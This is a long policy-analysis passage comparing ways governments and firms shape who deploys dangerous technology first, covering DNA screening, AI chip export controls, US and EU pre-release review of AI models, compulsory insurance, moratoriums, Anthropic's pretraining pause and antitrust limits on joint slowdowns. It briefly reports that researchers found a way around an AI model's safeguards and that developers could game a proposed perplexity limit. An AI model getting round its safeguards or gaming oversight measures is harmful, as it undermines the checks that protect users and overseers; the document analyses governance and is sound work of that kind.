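American policy has relied on guidance and on conditions attached to federal research money. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill went to a Senate committee, and AIP's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, listed no further action as of the end of April. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Britain issued non-binding guidance in October 2024.

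A law would impose few new costs on companies that already screen orders. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports the Senate bill, points out that many leading American firms already follow such standards. Those firms pay for checks that a less careful competitor can skip, and customers who might fail the checks have a reason to choose that competitor. A national law would remove this advantage from domestic competitors but not from foreign ones. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site, so a law that covered only mail-order companies would become less useful as those machines improved.

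Screening did not prevent the horsepox project. The Alberta team bought its DNA from a company that screened orders, but screening is meant to let through customers like a university virologist with a research project.

### Advanced chips

Training a leading AI model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the best chips and the equipment for making them.

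The controls on equipment seem to have caused the longer delay. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits, and the Netherlands has withheld permission to export them to China since 2019. Chinese manufacturers have made AI chips with older machines, but at higher cost and in smaller numbers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine but had not yet produced working chips with it.

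The controls on finished chips have let more through. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nvidia, the main American supplier, also designed weaker chips that it could sell legally, and DeepSeek trained its widely praised V3 model on about 2,000 of them.

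American policy has also changed repeatedly. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists possible replacements ranging from a stricter worldwide licensing system to targeted controls on smuggling centres. That December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

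DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. This is good evidence that the controls hurt, since he had little reason to make American policy look effective, but it does not show how long they delayed any model. Chinese developers still released models in 2026 that were only months behind the best American ones at hacking. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller or Chinese developers might have served many more customers, but nobody knows, because there is no way to observe a China that could buy chips freely.

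Chip controls lose most of their effect once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help with such models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

### Permission before release

Suppose a licensing system requires the five actors in the earlier example to get approval from a reviewer whose estimate is no more accurate than theirs. The chance that someone takes the harmful step falls from 75% to 12%, because the reviewer would have to make a mistake too. But the reviewer would also block a good step (V = 1) 16% of the time, whereas without review someone would almost always take it.

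In 2026 the United States moved towards such a system without passing a law. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests to help. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

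Ten days later the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic said the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest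 in saying so, but the government did not publish evidence against its claims. The company did support giving the government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

The government lifted the controls after 19 days. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 was at first available only to American organisations.

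OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the request was voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that officials had begun deciding which companies got early access, but also that a White House official denied that the government gives approvals.

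The framework was ready in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers, who has seen it or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Secrecy may favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says the big developers have read the rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A president could also use an unpublished standard to reward friends and punish critics. This is the main worry of the Center for American Progress, although it accepts that another administration might also have restricted Anthropic's models.

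Developers can release general-purpose AI models in the EU without prior permission, but they face legal duties and penalties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, require changes, impose fines and ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission says the office prefers to begin with technical discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a developer offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that promise binding.

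| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers can offer the government early access | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks, but need no approval |
| Power to stop a model | Export controls | The AI Office can order its restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Open-weight models | The framework does not restrict them after release | The law covers those with systemic risk |
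| Foreign developers | The framework relies on their cooperation | The law covers them if they offer models in the EU |
| Main penalty | Loss of access to foreign users, which in practice meant all users | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's powers apply wherever a company is based. But using them takes staff and information. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to another article by Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents.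 Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter complaining that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that a member of the European Parliament had already objected that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

The EU has also delayed the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, until December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

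The EU's computing threshold is easy to apply but will become less effective over time. Tech Policy Press notes that developers know how much computing a model will need before they train it, but that better algorithms and further training that takes little computing can produce a dangerous model below the threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ calculations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it must first know that the model is dangerous.

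### Rules that follow the actor

Some laws apply to a country's citizens wherever they are. For example, American courts can try an American for making biological weapons abroad. Such laws are much rarer in medical research, though governments have tried them in the related field of surrogacy. New South Wales in Australia banned arranging commercial surrogacy abroad in 2010, and Italy extended its surrogacy ban to citizens abroad in 2024. Prosecutors in New South Wales have hardly used the ban, partly because the evidence is usually in a foreign clinic and punishing the parents may hurt the child.

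Even weak enforcement could matter. In the earlier example of 50 teams, if a law reduced each team's chance of going abroad from 2% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one goes would fall from 64% to 22%. But such a law would also restrict people whose home country has a bad rule. Pincus and Rock, for example, would have been breaking the law if Massachusetts had applied its contraception ban to their work in Puerto Rico.

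Regulators and journals can refuse results that researchers obtained unethically. The FDA accepts a foreign trial it did not authorise in advance only if the trial met standards of good clinical practice, including independent ethical review. Many medical journals also require proof of ethical approval. These requirements make moving research abroad to avoid ethical rules less useful to anyone who needs a licensed product or a publication.

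How well refusal works depends on whether anyone checks. In 2019, Wendy Rogers and colleagues reviewed 445 published studies of transplants in China. Transplant organisations had long condemned the use of organs from executed prisoners, but 92.5% of the studies did not report whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and 99% did not report that donors had consented. Yet 73% reported ethics committee approval, so editors had asked for paperwork without finding out where the organs came from.

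Refusing data also means losing any useful knowledge it contains, and the data from the plutonium injections was useful. Refusal does not deter a clinic whose customers pay for a baby and do not care whether a journal publishes the case.

**China responded to He Jiankui's experiment** by changing its domestic law. A court had convicted him of practising medicine illegally because no crime specifically covered implanting edited embryos. A criminal law amendment that took effect in March 2021 created one, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The civil code and a new biosecurity law added general duties on genetic research, and in 2023 China extended its ethical review rules to more kinds of institution. The sociologist Joy Zhang warned that year that the new rules still did not adequately address private companies. No further births from edited embryos are known in China or anywhere else,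 so it is hard to credit the Chinese law for their absence.

A rule can also apply to an activity regardless of who pays for it. In Britain, anyone who creates a human embryo outside the body needs a licence, whether public money, a company or a patient funds the work. This avoids the kind of gap that American rules on biological research have had since the 1970s. The Senate's DNA screening bill would apply the same principle to gene synthesis. But a general rule also covers much more work that is harmless, so a badly drafted one does more damage than a badly drafted funding condition.

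### When rules bind only the compliant

The main objection to all these measures is that only careful actors obey them. The rules would then make careless actors even more likely to deploy first, which is the problem they are meant to prevent.

Even nuclear controls partly fit this description. India, Pakistan and South Africa built their first nuclear devices after 1970 while outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left the treaty before testing one. Countries that joined the treaty and complied with it, such as Sweden and Japan, do not have nuclear weapons.

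The American framework for AI fits this pattern better. It applies to developers that want good relations with Washington, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying that "China doesn't care about that". Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 a day after Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5, which had far stronger safeguards. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that month that limits on American releases could help Chinese competitors. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable 5, though, so criminals did not gain an equal replacement.

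The government chose not to apply its AI vetting plan to open models after their release, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Doing so might have been difficult anyway. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions leave only a narrow path to regulating open models. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, including a trade blacklist that would cut off American access without a licence.

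Rules that bind only compliant actors can still reduce the number of harmful first uses. Suppose the reviewer in the licensing example has authority over the four careful actors but not the tolerant one. Someone takes the harmful step 54% of the time, compared with 75% without any review and 12% if the reviewer can stop everyone. But the tolerant actor is involved in 93% of those cases, up from two thirds without review.

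That is a poor trade if careful actors would have deployed a safer version. In the earlier race between a careful team with a safety level of 0.8 and a lax one with 0.3, the chance of disaster was 50% when skill mattered a lot (μ = 5). A rule that stopped only the careful team would guarantee that the lax team won and raise the chance of disaster to 70%.

This assumes that the lax team can finish. If the rule also controls an input the team needs, and the team has only a 30% chance of getting that input, the chance of disaster falls to 21%. Even if only the careful team obeys the law, the rule reduces the danger as long as the lax team's chance of getting the input is below about 71%. Above that, the rule increases the danger.

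Scarce inputs that officials can trace fall below such a point much more easily than cheap ones that anyone can copy.

| Input | How an unwilling actor could get it | Likely effect of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Build a plant, or find a state that will help | Years of delay, and sometimes failure |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | Develop one without the only supplier | Years of delay |
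| Advanced AI chips | Smuggle them, or buy weaker ones | Higher costs and smaller projects |
| Synthetic DNA | Find a supplier that does not screen | Modest, unless nearly all suppliers screen well |
| Published model weights | Download them | Almost none |

Controls on chips are better at limiting who can train a leading model than who can use one, because training takes far more chips. Smugglers can hide a few hundred chips, which are enough to run a powerful model, but a training centre with 100,000 chips needs as much electricity as a small city and is hard to conceal.

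The last practical chance to apply a rule to an open-weight model is before publication, when only the developer has the weights. At that stage, American and European officials have limited influence over Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot, while China's government has a great deal. It already requires companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, mostly to control political content, and it could add tests of hacking ability to the same process.

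## Measures that change what going first pays

A government can influence who deploys a dangerous technology first without restricting who can use it, by changing what the first actor stands to gain or lose. The best-measured attempt was in the Texas oil fields, though it dealt with an old hazard rather than a new one.

### Insurance for Texas drillers

Drillers must plug an oil well when they finish with it, because an open well can leak oil and salt water into groundwater. Small drillers could avoid the cost by going out of business and leaving the well to the state, so many were effectively judgment-proof. In 2001 Texas passed a law that made drillers buy insurance for damage beyond what their own assets would cover. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based the price on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage,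 so poor companies with bad records paid the most.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) separates the law's effect from everything else that changed in 2002 by comparing similar firms that came under the law in different months. Starting that March, each driller had to show that it had cover when it renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had already assigned. A firm due in April and a similar one due in November therefore faced the same oil price but different rules for seven months.

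In a normal year about 10% of drillers left the industry, and the requirement added five or six percentage points, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Nearly all the extra departures were small firms. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left in the first year of the requirement, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7% left in each year. Oil and gas output from the smaller four fifths of firms fell by about 5% when the requirement took effect for them, but did not measurably drop at renewal time in other years.

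The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%, and departing firms abandoned about 3 wells a month, down from about 16. These figures compare one period with another, so other changes could have contributed. But large firms' violations hardly changed. The small firms with the worst records left, and most of their production moved to larger firms with better ones. Some expensive drilling stopped, which may have been a benefit if it would have done more damage than the oil was worth.

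Compulsory insurance could also remove a careless firm's head start. In the earlier example, a firm with $50 million in assets skipped $3 million of safety work and launched a year before its large competitor, because it could never pay for a $1 billion disaster. If the law made it buy full cover at a fair price, the premium would be $10 million for the dangerous version and $1 million for the safer one. The firm would then lose $4 million on the dangerous version and make $2 million on the safer one, just as the large firm would, so it would do the safety work.

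But this assumes the insurer can tell whether a firm has done the safety work. If it can't, both versions cost the same to insure, and the firm has no reason to pay for the safer one.

### Capping the bill for nuclear accidents

Congress had the opposite problem with nuclear power, where large manufacturers such as General Electric and Westinghouse were unwilling to risk their whole business on a few reactors. In 1957 private insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage per reactor, while a government study that year estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

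The cap brought in companies with a lot to lose, which might otherwise have left the field to companies with very little. It also gave them less reason to be careful, because no company would have to pay for damage above the cap. Economists dispute how much this was worth to the companies. A 1990 estimate put the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor under the current rules, but other economists later corrected it to about $2.3 million.

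Starting in 1975, Congress replaced the government's money with a pool funded by the industry. After a serious accident at any plant in the country, every operator must now contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. This gives operators a financial reason to worry about the least careful plant, which is rare among competitors. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the operators also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and its ratings affect what they pay for property insurance.

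### Insuring a first use

Texas insurers knew roughly what it costs to plug a well and could look up each driller's record. With a new technology, insurers have no past claims to go on, and the worst losses may be larger than any of them can pay. AI adds a further difficulty because insurers depend on most of their customers not making claims in the same year. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one flaw could hurt them all at once.

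Some governments require companies to show that they can pay for harm from risky first uses. California makes companies that test self-driving cars show that they can pay $5 million in damages. For commercial rocket launches, the US regulator estimates the largest loss that is reasonably likely and makes the launch company insure against it, up to $500 million. European rules require arrangements to compensate people hurt in clinical trials, but the amount covered can be too small. TeGenero, whose antibody nearly killed six volunteers in London in 2006, reportedly had only £2 million of cover.

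Proposals for compulsory AI insurance have made little progress. In 2020 the European Parliament called for it for high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission left it out of its 2022 proposal on AI liability, which it abandoned in 2025. Late that year several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. A few specialist firms sell cover for narrower failures, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information.

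In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out five principles for American legislation. They include risk assessments and outside testing, but not compulsory insurance. Amodei does want existing liability to remain. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own. The harm from a disaster could easily exceed the assets of even a very large AI company, and then Shavell's argument applies to that company too.

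Insurance would probably work best for frequent, moderate harms with a clear cause. It suits a faulty medical chatbot better than an open-weight model that a stranger has modified or an edited embryo whose problems might appear decades later.

### Agreeing to wait

Competitors can also promise each other to hold back, so that none of them falls behind by being careful. The best-known example is the recombinant DNA moratorium of July 1974, when Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied for the seven months until the Asilomar conference. There, about 140 people agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that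 matched the danger, and to keep postponing the riskiest experiments.

Conditions in 1974 were unusually favourable for a moratorium. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and they relied on each other for materials. Stanley Cohen, who supplied a widely used carrier molecule, made recipients promise not to use it for the riskiest experiments. Breaking the moratorium also offered little profit, since Genentech did not yet exist, and everyone knew that a conference at Asilomar would soon review it. But attending the conference did not guarantee good faith. Soviet scientists came at about the time their government was setting up Biopreparat, its secret weapons network.

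Calls to hold off heritable editing have a more mixed record. He Jiankui ignored the 2015 summit's position within three years. In March 2019, a group of 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a moratorium of perhaps five years. Under their plan, any country could then allow a particular use if it first gave public notice and consulted widely. Governments never adopted it. Also in 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

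Nobody besides He Jiankui is known to have produced a gene-edited child in the eight years since he announced the first births, though a third child was born from his own experiment in 2019. Laws are probably part of the reason, since a 2020 survey of 106 countries found that 75 prohibited the procedure. Unlike the 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, the ten-year moratorium that three professional societies now want would have to restrain companies with investors to satisfy.

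Scientists have tried to act earlier on mirror life. A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the proteins and DNA found in every known organism. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then spread unchecked. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to support the attempt, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell, gave up the project and joined the call.

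Nobody is known to have broken this agreement in its first two years, but keeping it has been fairly easy because the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Adamala's decision is better evidence of restraint than the compliance of people who could not have built one anyway.

### Technologies left alone

Restraint can last for decades. AI Impacts' study of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially where the law supported them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have lost its standing among doctors as well as facing fines. Restraint can also reinforce itself. As countries built fewer nuclear power stations, engineers learned less about building them cheaply, so the stations stayed expensive and fewer people wanted them.

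The study is weaker evidence than the sums involved suggest, because it is unclear who would have received the money. Earlier Covid-19 vaccines would have been worth a great deal to the public, but Pfizer might not have sold many more doses. A technology worth a trillion dollars to the world may not strongly tempt anyone if no single company would earn much from it. AI developers, by contrast, can charge for what they build. The study's three cases were also chosen because people had held back, so they can't show how often people do.

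Geoengineering has since produced an exception that fits the selection claim. A Harvard team spent years seeking outside approval to release a small amount of mineral dust in the stratosphere, and cancelled the experiment in 2024 without releasing any. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched two balloons from Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without asking anyone. The company later sold "cooling credits", and Mexico said it would ban such experiments. The first release thus came from the group with no outside oversight, but the amounts were far too small to affect the climate, and restraint on releases large enough to do so has held.

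### One company waits

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main purpose was to let Anthropic protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

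*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities only very briefly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low.

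In the group's model, an AI system's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments, and AI does a growing share of that work. Better AI therefore speeds up the research that leads to still better AI. Delaying one pretraining run interrupts only a small part of this loop. The experiments continue, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than a November run would have. Anthropic mostly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If, for example, the new model would make research 6% faster, getting it 42 days late sets progress back by about two and a half days.

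The project's other estimates show how much depends on what a company stops doing.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
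| Limiting research on capabilities to 15% of computing power | Very rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress | About a year |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. It delays progress more than the longer pause does because it applies to every new model, so the lost time accumulates. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Even these waits have a limited effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The last estimate in the table, from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), is much larger because the limit would slow the experiments themselves. All four estimates are uncertain forecasts from people who want a much longer slowdown.

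The six weeks could still be worth more than two or three days. If someone stole the model's weights, a less constrained actor would have the same ability with no lag, so better security could matter more than the delay. Lifland also thinks short waits are useful practice for longer ones.

Waiting may not let every rival take the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. Their argument applies only to rivals that depend on copying. A company such as OpenAI, which can train a leading model on its own, could use the delay to get ahead.

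Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's caution. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and the strategy also helps Anthropic recruit. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates may cite a practice only to fit in.

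Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. Investors may have approved of the caution, or they may have agreed with the forecasters that the delay would cost very little.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave anything up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and they may be able to answer such questions.

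### When waiting together may be illegal

A company that waits alone can fall behind, so it has reason to ask its competitors to wait too. Anthropic's Amodei did this on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. They argue that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

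American law generally allows a company to slow down on its own, but an agreement between competitors to do so can be illegal. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object only to the companies choosing "collective restraint" over individual accountability, so they accept this distinction. They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and four executives publicly praising the same idea may not count as one.

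Antitrust law may prohibit companies from agreeing to stop, even if their motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by saying that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The law can therefore block the agreement that would help most in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm wants to stop only if its rival does.

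Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later dismissed the exemption request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a different structure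 for safety talks.

Antitrust experts mostly opposed an exemption too, but many wanted the authorities to explain what companies may do together. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a particular plan. Private customers could still sue, as these subscribers did. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the department and the Federal Trade Commission are also updating their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the argument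 about a waiver.

Companies run little antitrust risk by sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour. They run much more by agreeing on how fast to develop new models, although such an agreement would do the most to end a race. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that developers could game the measure. If a government imposed such a limit, the companies would not need to agree on it among themselves, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation.

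An agreement also binds only those who join it. If the four careful actors in the earlier example share their estimates and act together while the risk-tolerant one stays out, the chance that someone takes the harmful step falls from 75% to 51%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the risk-tolerant actor.

### Rewarding care

Governments can also reward caution by buying safer products. In the mid-1980s, when American car makers had largely given up on airbags, the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with airbags for its own fleet, and Ford soon offered them to other buyers. A large customer can also discourage caution, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it dropped Anthropic for keeping limits on how the military could use its models.

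Faster approval for products with good safety evidence could let careful firms launch before careless ones. Suppose safety work takes a year, and a regulator needs three months to review a product with good evidence but 18 months to review one without it. The careful firm launches after 15 months and the careless one after 18. The US Food and Drug Administration piloted a similar scheme for medical software, in which nine companies could qualify for a lighter review by showing good safety practices. It concluded in 2022 that it would need a new law to run such a scheme properly.

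Shared safety work makes precautions quicker for everyone, so skipping them saves less time. In the earlier two-team race, the laxer team won 88% of the time when skill mattered least. If shared tools halved the time precautions take, it would win 72% of the time. But Stafford and colleagues found that safer technology can also tempt actors to use a more powerful version they had been avoiding.

The table covers these measures and the earlier ones that limit who can act.

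| Measure | How it affects who goes first | Whom it is least likely to affect |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on scarce inputs | Fewer actors are able to deploy | Those who can make, smuggle or copy the input |
| Screening of DNA orders | Fewer people can get dangerous sequences | Buyers with an unscreened supplier or a plausible reason |
| Permission before release | A second opinion catches over-optimistic estimates | Developers outside the reviewer's authority |
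| Laws that apply abroad, and refusal of unethical results | Moving to a laxer country gains less | Clinics that need neither a licence at home nor a publication |
| Rules that apply whoever pays | Private money no longer avoids review | People working in secret |
| Compulsory insurance | Firms with few assets must pay for their risks in advance | Firms beyond the reach of the courts |
| Caps on liability | Wealthy, cautious firms enter, but with less reason for care | Firms that already had little to lose |
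| Agreed moratoriums | Careful actors can wait without losing their place to each other | Anyone who does not join |
| One company's delay | The company gains time for safety work and sets an example | Rivals that do not depend on its models |
| Purchasing rules and faster approval | Care brings sales or an earlier launch | Firms that need neither the customer nor the approval |
| Shared safety work | Skipping precautions saves less time | Actors that would skip even cheap precautions |
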